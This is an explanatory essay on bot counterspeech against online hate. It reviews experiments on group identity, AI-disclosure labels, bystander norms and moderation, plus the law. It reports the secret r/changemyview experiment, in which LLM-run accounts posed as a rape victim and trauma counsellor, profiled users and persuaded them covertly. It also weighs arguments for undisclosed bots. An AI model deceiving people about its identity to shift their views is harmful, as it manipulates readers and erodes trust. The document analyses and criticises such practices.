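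The third study used groups that people do keep apart, with 459 students and 407 retired people. This time, a reply from the participant's own group made counterspeech seem more typical of that group. But participants were no more supportive of the reply overall, and no more willing to speak up in daily life, than when it came from the other group. Cypris's analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. Participants who thought their group favoured counterspeech supported it more, but something else about hearing it from their own side reduced their support. The dissertation speculates that people who see outsiders object may want to show that their own group is just as decent.

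The experiment could randomly assign the speaker, but not what participants believed about their group. Someone who likes a reply will probably also say that it reflects "my group's values". In the first experiment the correlation between the two answers was 0.71, so they may partly measure the same thing. Although a distinct in-group speaker can fairly clearly change a perceived norm, it is much less clear that the new perception then changes behaviour.

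The comments participants wrote give slightly more evidence that in-group speakers have a greater influence. The published coefficients imply that about 20% of participants objected to the hateful comment after someone from their own group had done so, compared with 12% after someone from the other group had. For a later hateful comment that nobody had answered, the figures were 22% and 16%. Neither difference was significant after correction. Participants also objected more often after a neutral reply from their own group than after one from the other group, so some may just have been more willing to join a conversation among their peers.

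### What a bot can borrow

A program can falsely appear to be white, Muslim, retired or a resident of Station Road. Greg's influence came entirely from a cartoon and some bought followers. Only three of the 242 men accused Munger's accounts of being bots, and he expected that suspicion to weaken the effect. To avoid such suspicion, Bilewicz's team bought an account with a posting history. A bot that relies on false membership has to deceive the offender, and it also deceives bystanders. If a bot poses as five regulars who object to attacks on the hostel families, Anna will revise her view of the forum because of five people who don't exist.

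The sectarianism experiment suggests a more honest way to gain influence. Mohammed Ahmed was invented, but the endorsement seems to have been the part of the message that mattered, and a bot can pass on a real endorsement as easily as a person can. The operator would have to find an authority the offenders respect, who may not be one the operator respects. In the Gulf, an appeal to Arab unity with an endorsement worked no better than sending no message.

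A bot can also speak openly for a body the community knows, such as its moderators. It needs no invented biography, because it passes on the decision of people who belong to the community and can enforce its rules. None of these experiments reports how well that works. Cypris came close to testing this in the first university experiment, where some replies came from a chatbot that students at one of the two universities had supposedly built, but the dissertation doesn't report whether participants reacted to it differently. On the Station Road forum, a bot speaking for the moderators could link to the rule the offender broke and the thread where members agreed on it, and Anna could check both.

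## What changes when a bot says it is a bot?

A bot that replies to the Station Road post with the police figures can disclose that it is a program. The figures are just as accurate, and anyone who doubts them can still look them up. But if the bot posts "We don't talk about people like that here" and admits to being a program, readers know that the speaker isn't one of the "we". Disclosure can make a reply less persuasive as an argument and also weaker as a sign that members of the community disapprove.

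The loss of the social signal may well be larger, because a bot's objection doesn't show that anyone in the community disapproves. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that most regulars dislike the attacks on the hostel families and a 50% chance that few do. She expects regulars to object to 60% of attacks if most dislike them, and to 10% if few do. When a regular objects, her estimate that most dislike the attacks should rise from 50% to about 86% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). A bot that answers every attack would object in either case, so its reply should leave her estimate at 50%.

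Real bots probably do a little better than this, since somebody chose to run the bot and the moderators let it stay. But ten replies from it reveal no more disapproval than one, which matters for any tipping point that depends on how many people seem to object. The offender may also care less about being criticised by a program. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that people don't fear being judged by a computer and make less effort to impress it. That could make it easier for the offender to admit a mistake in a private conversation, but it could equally weaken a public rebuke, which relies on the offender caring what others think.

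### Does the label weaken the argument?

Most experiments suggest that very little changes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The effect with the AI label differed by 0.1 points from the effect with no label, and was 1 point smaller than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the label called the AI an expert, which is more flattering than "bot" beside a username.

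Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a card and a permanent banner saying that an AI was writing. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no new information. A label could matter more on a forum, where readers may assume that an account belongs to a person.

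Two experiments have tested this by telling some people that the machine was human, and their results differ. Boissin and colleagues described their debunking model to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and found no significant difference in how far beliefs fell. The word "expert" didn't rule out an AI, though, and 21% of the people who saw it suspected one.

Ballot and colleagues used a more elaborate deception. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some knew they were debating an AI. Others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. The same model wrote the replies for both groups. Belief fell by about 13 points among people who thought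 they were talking to a human and by 7 among those who knew it was an AI.

That gap probably overstates the effect of the label. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human group judging by the published statistics, but kept sceptical people in the AI group. On the extreme assumption that the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have cut the human group's average from 13 points to about 9. People may also particularly want a human when the subject is health, as the researchers suggest.

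Labeling a text as AI-written can lower readers' opinion of it without changing how much it persuades them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. When a line at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT, readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it did not change significantly. The participants were a random sample of the population rather than a panel of volunteers, so the study is unusually good evidence about ordinary readers. However, they read the article in 2024, when many had hardly heard of generative AI.

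### Saying what the bot is for

Disclosing the bot's purpose can damage a persuasion campaign much more than disclosing that it is a bot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a stated position and hide its aim of persuading. Support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for it, neither of which happened with the label alone.

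Admitting a bot's purpose may not always halve its effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and the dialogue worked almost as well as usual. The two studies differed in their subjects, models and disclosures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card revealed an instruction to conceal something, and their experiment can't separate people's reaction to that from their reaction to the purpose itself. A bot with nothing to conceal might therefore lose less of its effect by disclosing its purpose.

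Whether readers see the bot as politically biased may also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger version of the treatment. A bot that defends refugees will look partisan to many of the people it answers, with or without a bot label. In contrast, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people using a flattering chatbot, found that a basic AI disclosure made no detectable difference. Stronger warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less but had little effect on how much it influenced them.

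### Who loses trust?

Disclosing that a bot is a bot may hurt the person or organization behind it more than it weakens the bot's argument. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), and whether or not participants already suspected AI use, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). A moderator who announces that a bot will answer hateful posts may therefore lose some trust among the members whose support the bot depends on.

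Labels also affect how readers judge the messages around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Any forum with a bot has a similar mix. The same paper cites evidence that when only some items carry a warning of inaccuracy, readers find the unmarked ones more credible. If AI labels work the same way, operators who label their bots will make other operators' undisclosed bots more credible.

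### Praise from a person and from a program

None of these experiments measured how a label affects approval or disapproval. The closest field evidence comes from *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), which gave awards to Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest communities, avoiding sensitive subjects. Each award was a badge worth about a dollar, with a short private message. It came either from an account that looked like an ordinary person's or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop".

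The message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or the post having won a lottery. Combining these with two kinds of account made eight treatments. There was also a control group that received nothing, and each group contained about 270 contributions. Oda and colleagues expected bots to have more influence when they gave logic or the lottery as the reason, and people to have more when they praised empathy or morals. They reasoned that people don't regard machines as moral agents, so a machine's moral approval should mean little.

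Recipients were significantly less likely to reply to the bot than to the apparent human. This is the clearest sign that people treat approval from a program differently, though a reply is a small thing. Neither the bot's awards nor the apparent human's made people more active. Choosing recipients by lottery had seemed to suit a bot, but it had its worst results when a bot did it. Over the following 12 hours, recipients of the bot's lottery award posted fewer contributions and fewer words than the control group, and wrote in a less positive tone.

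The lottery result may not be real. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons, but reported uncorrected figures after most results came out null. The smallest of the three probabilities was 0.9%, which would not be significant under a strict correction for just six tests, and the experiment involved many more. Oda and colleagues also found that moral praise from an apparent human was followed by more votes for the recipient's later contributions, but say that this effect disappears after correction.

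The experiment also tested praise rather than criticism, and only the recipient could see who had sent the award and why. It therefore can't show how an offender would react to a public objection from a bot that identifies itself. Oda and colleagues cite research in which people had weaker reactions, both positive and negative, to machines than to humans. A labelled bot might therefore shame offenders less and provoke fewer of the hostile replies that counterspeakers usually get.

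Some evidence suggests that a bot's disapproval would still have some influence. Oda and colleagues cite experiments in which robots caused people to conform. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang and colleagues found that bystanders generally took a counterspeech chatbot's replies as a signal of community norms. The study compared eight ways for the bot to reply but didn't compare the bot with a person, so it can't show how much stronger a person's signal would have been.

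### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

Members of the Reddit community r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined in using accounts run by language models. They describe the method in an anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

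For each post, models drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before it went out, usually about 15 minutes after the post appeared. Some replies used only the post itself. For others, a model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A third version imitated comments that had won deltas. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

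The replies earned deltas 17% of the time without personal information, 18% with it and 9% when they imitated the community's style, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. The write-up treats this as evidence that the models were far more persuasive than people. But the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, not from a randomly assigned group making a comparable effort. The researchers also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they commented on, because they dropped those that were later deleted. A delta is a public courtesy in a community that rewards open-mindedness, so it's a weaker sign of private belief than a survey answer.

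Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may have changed their minds because of invented experiences. According to the researchers, no member ever voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

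The community's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after more than a month of discussions with the researchers, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some expressing a loss of trust. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's ban on AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands.

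The university's response changed as the criticism grew. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The committee planned to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that moderators had feared publication would encourage similar experiments.

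Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Distrust can weaken the effect of counterspeech. If Anna thinks there is an even chance that a hidden bot answers every attack on her forum, an objection from an apparent regular should raise her estimate from 50% to only 59%, instead of 86%. Her suspicion makes a real regular's objection count for less, even if there is no bot.

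### The law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. July's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change that date. It did give older systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark generated text in a machine-readable way (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and that deadline has also passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

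Publishers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. If a person approves every reply, as in the Polish experiment, that label might not be needed. But the exception doesn't cover the separate duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. On a plain reading, that duty applies to a language model that answers strangers on a forum. A simple program that posts prewritten sentences may not count as an AI system.

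American state laws can be much narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids misleading people in the state about a bot's artificial identity, but as passed it covers only attempts to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots that might mislead consumers in trade. A bot that defends the hostel families, sells nothing and keeps out of elections would probably fall outside both laws. Platform rules may still apply. For example, Reddit asks developers in its community guidelines for bots to put the word "bot" in the username.

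The main field tests of bot counterspeech, by Bilewicz and colleagues and by Bär and colleagues, used accounts that looked human. They are therefore weak evidence about bots that identify themselves, as the law now expects of European operators. The Polish bot did identify itself, but the fall in likes for the tweets it answered was too fragile to show whether such bots work.

### The case for hiding the bot

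A defender of covert counterspeech could appeal to pluralistic ignorance. If most regulars privately dislike the attacks, a few bots posing as regulars would lead Anna to a true belief by deceiving her. But the operator would have to know what the regulars think. If a survey showed this, an open bot could post the result, and the label would do little harm because the evidence comes from the members. Lee and colleagues improved Americans' picture of one another's views just by giving them accurate figures. Without a survey, the operator is guessing, and Anna may speak up expecting support that never comes.

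Another defence of hiding the bot is that words persuade by their content, regardless of who wrote them. One reader argued this in a comment on Retraction Watch's report, adding that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. This is largely right for arguments, but it also removes most of the reason to hide the bot, since labels seem to make arguments only slightly less persuasive. Concealment would probably help most when the message is "people here disapprove", but then the bot's false identity is the evidence for the claim. A pseudonymous regular at least holds the opinion, and other members can question them about it.

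A bot that doesn't say it is a bot deceives bystanders who have done nothing to deserve it, as well as the offender. The offender may seem to deserve little sympathy, especially if hateful accounts on the same forum are also fake. But anyone who is sure of being right could use that certainty to excuse deception, including whoever runs the hateful accounts.

Researchers have a better reason for secrecy than campaigners, because a label could change the behaviour they want to measure. Oda and colleagues also worked without consent and used what they call a mild form of deception. But they had ethical approval, gave their accounts no invented life stories and avoided sensitive subjects, so their experiment imposed much less on its participants than the one on r/changemyview. Once the awards appeared to do no good, they also decided that collecting more data would be ethically problematic.

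Another reader of the Retraction Watch report, drawing on the work of the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested that when secrecy is necessary, researchers can still ask people to consent to that type of secret. A forum could vote on whether to allow undisclosed bots for six months, without learning which accounts they were. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can change the software through which people use open social networks such as Bluesky. Volunteers who had agreed to some deception could install a version that randomly shows or hides the word "bot" beside the same rebuke, and then estimate how many members disapprove.

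## What do bystanders learn from seeing counterspeech?

Even when Anna is sure that a regular wrote a reply, she can draw more than one conclusion from it. On the Station Road thread, she sees the post calling the hostel families thieves and a reply telling its author to stop. The reply suggests that people in the group disapprove of such posts (an injunctive norm), while the post suggests that people there write them (a descriptive norm). If a moderator had deleted the post before she arrived, she would have seen neither the post nor the reply.

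Anna may also learn another descriptive norm from the reply, that members here speak up. A reader who dislikes refugees may feel freer to say so after seeing that others do, while Anna may feel readier to object after seeing someone else object.

Leaving hate speech in view probably does harm. *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice* describes a survey of 1,007 adults in which frequent exposure to hate speech was associated with less sensitivity to offensive language and more prejudice. In a laboratory experiment that followed, the exposure itself increased prejudice. Counterspeech has to do enough good to outweigh this harm.

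### Answering hate or deleting it

For *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) built an online forum to compare the two approaches. In August 2016 they paid 180 people living in Germany €3 each to comment on nine pictures about refugees, feminism, gay and transgender rights, or poverty. Under each picture, participants saw a short thread of comments that the researchers had collected from other people.

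The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the forum. The baseline threads had two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments. The moderately censored threads left out the hostile ones, and the heavily censored threads had only three friendly comments. Nobody told participants that anything was missing. The counterspeech version kept the hostile comments but added reproofs such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

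Three raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen scored each new comment from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). They also marked comments that contained hate speech, such as slurs, negative stereotypes or calls for violence.

| Threads participants saw | Comments they wrote | Average hostility | Very hostile comments (7 or above) | Comments marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
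| Baseline | 375 | 4.63 | 24 | 48 |
| Hostile comments with reproofs | 373 | 4.49 | 18 | 51 |
| Moderately censored | 377 | 4.24 | 4 | 20 |
| Heavily censored | 344 | 4.23 | 15 | 28 |

Both kinds of censoring significantly reduced average hostility, but only moderate censoring significantly reduced the worst comments. The reproofs had no significant effect on any of the three measures.

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter suggest that the counterspeech threads sent conflicting signals, because the reproofs showed that hate was unacceptable while the comments above them showed that people posted it anyway. In an ambiguous situation, people may choose the interpretation that suits them. The reproofs were also rather hostile themselves, which may have added to the confusion.

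This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because nobody asked participants what they thought was common or acceptable on the forum. The reproofs' estimated effect on average hostility was a drop of 0.14 points, but the margin of error runs from a drop of 0.45 to a rise of 0.17, so they could have worked as well as censoring.

The design also put counterspeech at a disadvantage. The threads with reproofs had one friendly and one neutral comment, instead of the two of each in the baseline threads. On a real forum, a reproof doesn't replace a friendly comment. Participants also knew that their own comments would get no answer during the experiment, so they had little reason to fear a reproof.

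Simple imitation might explain some of the benefit of censoring, since people tend to match the tone around them. The researchers doubt this because the heavily censored threads, which were entirely friendly, drew more very hostile comments than the moderately censored ones. But one participant wrote seven of those 15 comments, so this is weak evidence against imitation.

Moderators can combine the two approaches by removing a post and leaving a public note that explains why. The note shows disapproval without displaying the hate. Wang and colleagues cite research in which such notes helped bystanders understand what a community accepts. A bot could easily write them. However, bystanders who can't see the post have to trust that the moderators were right to remove it.

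### Does one objection encourage others?

Bystanders can respond to counterspeech by posting less hate, as Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter hoped, or by objecting to hate themselves. The best evidence on objecting comes from another experiment in Cypris's dissertation. In it, 856 German adults visited a realistic mock forum up to five times over two weeks, making 3,605 recorded visits in total.

On each visit, participants saw 16 news headlines, four of which had a hateful comment. The main targets were Black people, Jews, homeless people and overweight people. During the first three visits, participants in the counterspeech group saw other users object to three of the four hateful comments. Those in the neutral group saw only neutral replies or none. Cypris recorded whether participants objected to the hateful comment that nobody else had challenged. On the last two visits, neither group saw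 counterspeech, so any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what participants had seen earlier.

After each visit, participants also rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that users of the forum speak out against hate speech.

| Visit | Neutral group: objected | Counterspeech group: objected | Neutral group: "users speak out" | Counterspeech group: "users speak out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
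| 1 | 9.6% | 17.1% | 3.09 | 4.37 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% | 2.95 | 4.80 |
| 4 (no counterspeech shown) | 20.6% | 26.5% | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| 5 (no counterspeech shown) | 17.5% | 25.3% | 3.31 | 3.76 |

Over all five visits, participants in the counterspeech group objected 20.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the neutral group. The difference was statistically significant and was still present six days after participants had last seen anyone object. The effect is modest, but a change in behavior is more valuable than a change in stated intentions.

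The ratings show that participants also learned a descriptive norm about objecting. Some of that learning was trivial, since people who had just watched users object would agree that users object. It also faded quickly once the objections stopped, and the gap between the groups' ratings fell from 1.85 points to 0.5 by the next visit. A forum may therefore need regular objections to keep its reputation for challenging hate. A program could supply them more reliably than volunteers, if members count its replies as evidence of what users do.

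Counterspeech also seems to have changed a personal belief. When Cypris asked participants about hateful comments in a separate, imaginary scenario, the counterspeech group rated the comments about 0.2 points more severe on a seven-point scale, a much smaller shift than the one in the perceived norm.

Cypris didn't ask about the injunctive norm, which is whether users disapproved of hate. *Sanctioning hate*, a conference abstract describing three experiments, comes closer to measuring this. Few participants objected to hate on their own initiative, but many more did when they could see that anonymous strangers had objected. Seeing these objections also made hate speech seem less appropriate. It didn't make rebuking people for hate seem any more acceptable, so learning that rebukes were welcome probably wasn't why participants joined in.

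In the same experiments, telling people beforehand that hate was inappropriate did not make them more likely to object to it, and may have made them less likely. The researchers suspect that participants saw no point in rebuking someone who had ignored an explicit rule. If so, pinning the rules to the top of a forum can't replace members who visibly act on them. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so its findings deserve less weight than Cypris's.

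### Did the perceived norm cause the objections?

Cypris estimates that the perceived norm accounts for 51% of the effect of seeing counterspeech, and the perceived severity of hate for about 17%. These figures come from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through a particular intermediate step.

Suppose seeing counterspeech leads five more people in every 100 to object. The analysis first measures how much counterspeech raises the perceived norm, say by one point. It then compares people who saw the same thing but rated the norm differently. If those who rated it one point higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to object, the analysis attributes half the effect, or 2.5 of the five extra objections, to the perceived norm.

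Cypris controlled who saw counterspeech, so the experiment can show that counterspeech raised the perceived norm. As in Cypris's experiments on group membership, however, the link between perceiving the norm and objecting is only a correlation. People who care a lot about racism may be more likely both to notice other people's objections and to object. Participants also rated the norm after they had used the forum. Someone who had just objected could reasonably have agreed that users speak out because they had done so themselves, in which case the behaviour would have caused the perception.

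In the neutral group, people who believed that users spoke out were less likely to object themselves. Cypris suggests that politics explains this. Right-leaning participants in that group gave the norm higher ratings, possibly because they didn't regard the comments as hate speech and so saw nothing that needed an answer. Some other difference between participants could similarly explain the positive correlation in the other group, so that correlation may be misleading too.

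The timing doesn't fit a simple norm explanation well either. The groups' ratings of the norm were furthest apart on visits 2 and 3, but their rates of objecting were closest on those visits. This could be chance, because each visit's difference in objections has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. It could also mean that people leave objecting to others when they see them doing it, and object themselves once the others stop.

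A stronger test would change the perceived norm directly. Researchers could tell a random half of participants what share of users dislike the hateful comments, then compare how often each half objects to them. Lee and colleagues similarly corrected Americans' beliefs about toxic Reddit users.

### One objector or several?

Participants in Cypris's forum saw several objections per visit, but many hateful posts get at most one reply. Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, found that one objector may not be enough. They showed British adults cartoons in which a white person shouts racist abuse at a dark-skinned person in a public place, such as a park or a bus stop, and asked them to rate how harmful each incident was, from 0 to 6.

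In the first experiment, with 329 participants, the cartoons had either one or three bystanders. When there was only one, participants rated the abuse as equally harmful whether that person objected or stayed silent. When there were three, participants rated it as less harmful if two objected than if nobody did. In the second experiment, with 269 participants, every cartoon had three bystanders, and between zero and three of them objected. Participants rated the abuse as significantly less harmful only when all three objected.

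The two experiments gave different results on whether a majority of objectors is enough to lower ratings. In the second, a majority's objections were also associated with lower ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In another of the team's calculations, perceived harm appeared to fall steadily with each extra objector, but the published margin of error is so implausibly small that the software probably failed to fit the model properly. Most participants in the first experiment also gave nearly every scene the highest possible rating, which left little room for objectors to make a difference.

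When Zapata and colleagues asked what a particular bystander had contributed, participants said that objecting reduced the harm, and they gave the most credit to someone who objected while the others stayed silent. But they didn't judge the incident as a whole to be less harmful. In the first experiment, participants also counted more supporters of the abuser when more bystanders were silent. Anna makes the same inference when she takes the regulars' silence as acceptance.

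Zapata and colleagues conclude that people judge an incident by the norm they see in the group's response. This is an interpretation, because they measured perceived harm rather than the perceived norm. Everyone in the cartoons can also see who is saying nothing, while nobody on the Station Road forum can see the silent readers. Three objections with no dissent might look unanimous there even if 300 people read the thread and moved on. So it may take fewer objectors to give an impression of agreement online than in a park.

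### What people say they would do

Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling Hate Speech Online*, tested single replies and found almost no effect. In July 2022 they showed 250 adults in the UK a Twitter thread containing a racist comment about Chinese people. Four groups each saw a different kind of reply, which tried to educate the offender, called on others to step in, changed the subject or insulted the offender. A fifth group saw no reply. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take each of eight actions, such as reporting the comment, comforting the person it attacked or sharing it.

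Educating, calling for help and insulting had none of the effects the researchers predicted. Changing the subject made people more inclined to ignore the hate, raising the average rating from 3.62 to 4.16. A reply that changes the subject may distract readers or suggest that its writer didn't think the hateful comment was serious.

The lack of other effects isn't strong evidence that single replies do nothing. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. In Cypris's experiment, seeing counterspeech changed behaviour by much less than that. Also, about half of the participants in Jia and Schumann's study were of Chinese background, and the comment attacked their own group, so they were targets rather than bystanders.

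Intentions are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Promising to confront a racist is easy, and Cypris cites research in which people were more willing to object in theory than in practice. But stated intentions can also understate the effect of counterspeech. In Cypris's experiment, counterspeech led more people to object on the forum but did not change how likely they said they were to object to an imaginary comment elsewhere. Both groups gave answers of about 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

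Perhaps people can't predict what they would do, or perhaps participants learned something about one forum and had no reason to apply it elsewhere. We would expect the second if counterspeech works through a local norm, since Anna can learn that Station Road members challenge abuse without learning anything about the customs of a newspaper's comment section. To find out, researchers would have to measure real objections both on the forum where participants saw counterspeech and on an unfamiliar one.

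### A bot in front of bystanders

The objections in these experiments appeared to come from people. Wang and colleagues tested how bystanders respond to objections from an openly automated account. They recruited 52 people in China aged 18 to 27 who used social media regularly and opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. Participants browsed an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and read hateful posts about gender, race, region or occupation taken from the real site. OpenAI's GPT-5 had written a reply to each post, which appeared under the name Civilbot with a tag identifying the bot as the platform's own.

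Each reply was a question or a statement, was friendly or sharp in tone, and appealed to reason or to feeling. Every participant saw all eight combinations, each on a different topic. On the Station Road forum, a friendly statement that appealed to reason might offer the police figures. A sharp question that appealed to feeling might ask the offender whether they were proud of frightening the hostel's children.

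On average, participants gave the bot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many found its arguments generic, shallow or irrelevant. Participants rated appeals to reason significantly higher than appeals to feeling, though the difference in perceived quality was clear only when the tone was friendly. In interviews, some said that emotional language sounded hollow coming from a program. One objected that the bot was "just typing words" when it said it stood with a group.

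This could be a problem for operators who want to use the empathy messages from the Twitter experiments, in which the accounts looked human. An appeal to the target's feelings may sound less sincere from a bot that identifies itself. But Wang and colleagues asked sympathetic bystanders what they thought of the replies, while the Twitter experiments recorded what offenders did, so these studies can't show whether the messages would work less well from such a bot.

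Participants also reported how confident they felt about objecting to hate, and how willing they were to take part, before and after seeing each reply. Both rose slightly, but every condition included a reply from the bot, so the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice or from having longer to think. The study's claim that tone influences bystanders' readiness to act relies mainly on the interviews. In the ratings, neither the tone nor any of the other choices significantly affected confidence or willingness.

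The interviews are more informative because they suggest why the overall effect was so small. People reacted to the bot in opposite ways. Some took it as an example to follow. One participant, who had read a post calling Koreans stingy and arrogant, said that the bot's reminder not to generalise had made them think of examples to use in a reply. Others were happy to let the bot reply for them, particularly if they disliked conflict. They could show their opposition by "liking" its comment, without getting into an argument.

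People also reacted differently to poor AI replies. One participant lost confidence after a weak answer, reasoning that an AI knew more about the subject and had still done badly. A reply that missed the point irritated another participant so much that they wanted to write a better one. Wang and colleagues suggest that confident people correct a bot's poor replies while less confident people give up. Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common each reaction is, so nobody knows whether a bot that replies poorly would increase or reduce the number of members who object.

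If members let the bot object for them, a forum could have an answer under every hateful post while fewer and fewer members wrote one themselves. Anna would see more counterspeech but learn less about what the regulars think. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants said the bot reassured them that they belonged to a larger majority opposed to hate. They may have been right, but a bot run by the platform is poor evidence that such a majority exists.

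Likes offer a way around this problem. If 40 regulars like the bot's reply to the Station Road post, Anna learns that 40 people she knows disapprove of the post, which she couldn't tell from the reply alone. The members would supply the evidence of the norm, and the bot's reply would let them do so in a second. Wang and colleagues let participants like the bot's replies but hid other people's likes, so their study can't show whether visible support would make bystanders more willing to speak up.

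The sample was small, young and mostly undergraduate, and the researchers chose people who already opposed hate. The study therefore can't show how the bot would affect the opinions or behaviour of readers who are undecided or who agree with the offender. Even in this group, though, one participant admitted to believing a hateful comment about Koreans until the bot's reply suggested a kinder view.

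Participants also thought the bot should sometimes not reply. Some felt that a stern reply to a mildly prejudiced remark seemed like an attack, and that moderators should remove extreme abuse instead. Several wanted the bot to answer only posts that were already attracting a lot of attention. This is sensible, because replies can lead a platform's algorithm to show a post to more people. A bot that answers an insult three people have read may expose hundreds more to it.

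## Can counterspeech shift the norms of a whole community?

In Cypris's experiment, people who saw others object to hate became slightly more likely to object themselves and to expect objections from other users. But the forum existed only for the study, and the objections were part of the design. For counterspeech to change the norms of a real community such as the Station Road forum, three things would have to happen. Members who had received no reply from a counterspeaker would have to behave differently. Members would also have to change what they expect of one another, so that Anna, for example, came to believe that most regulars disapprove of attacks on the hostel families. And both changes would have to last after the counterspeakers stopped, because if the attacks return the week the bot goes offline, members were only reacting to the bot.

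No published study appears to have shown all three in one community. A few have come close to showing one or two, mostly with human volunteers or posted rules instead of bots.

### When the members change but the norm doesn't

Hateful posting on a forum can fall because the membership changes, even if no member behaves differently. This is called a composition effect. Suppose 100 people post on the Station Road forum. Five of them write ten hateful posts a week each, 20 write one each, and the other 75 write none, which makes 70 a week. If a bot annoys the five so much that they leave, the weekly total falls to 20, a drop of 71%, although the other 95 members behave as before. If the five stay but 100 people who write no hateful posts join, the total is still 70 a week, but the rate per member halves.

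A composition effect can still help the hostel families, who see fewer attacks if the attackers leave. It might also start to change the norm, since Anna would see fewer attacks and might conclude that they are unusual. But if the remaining members expect the same of one another as before, the next five abusers will meet no more resistance than the last five did. The people who left may also be writing the same posts somewhere else, which was also a concern in the Reddit study of hostile replies.

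To tell the two kinds of change apart, researchers have to follow the people who were there at the start and separately count those who left and those who joined.

### Posted rules on r/science

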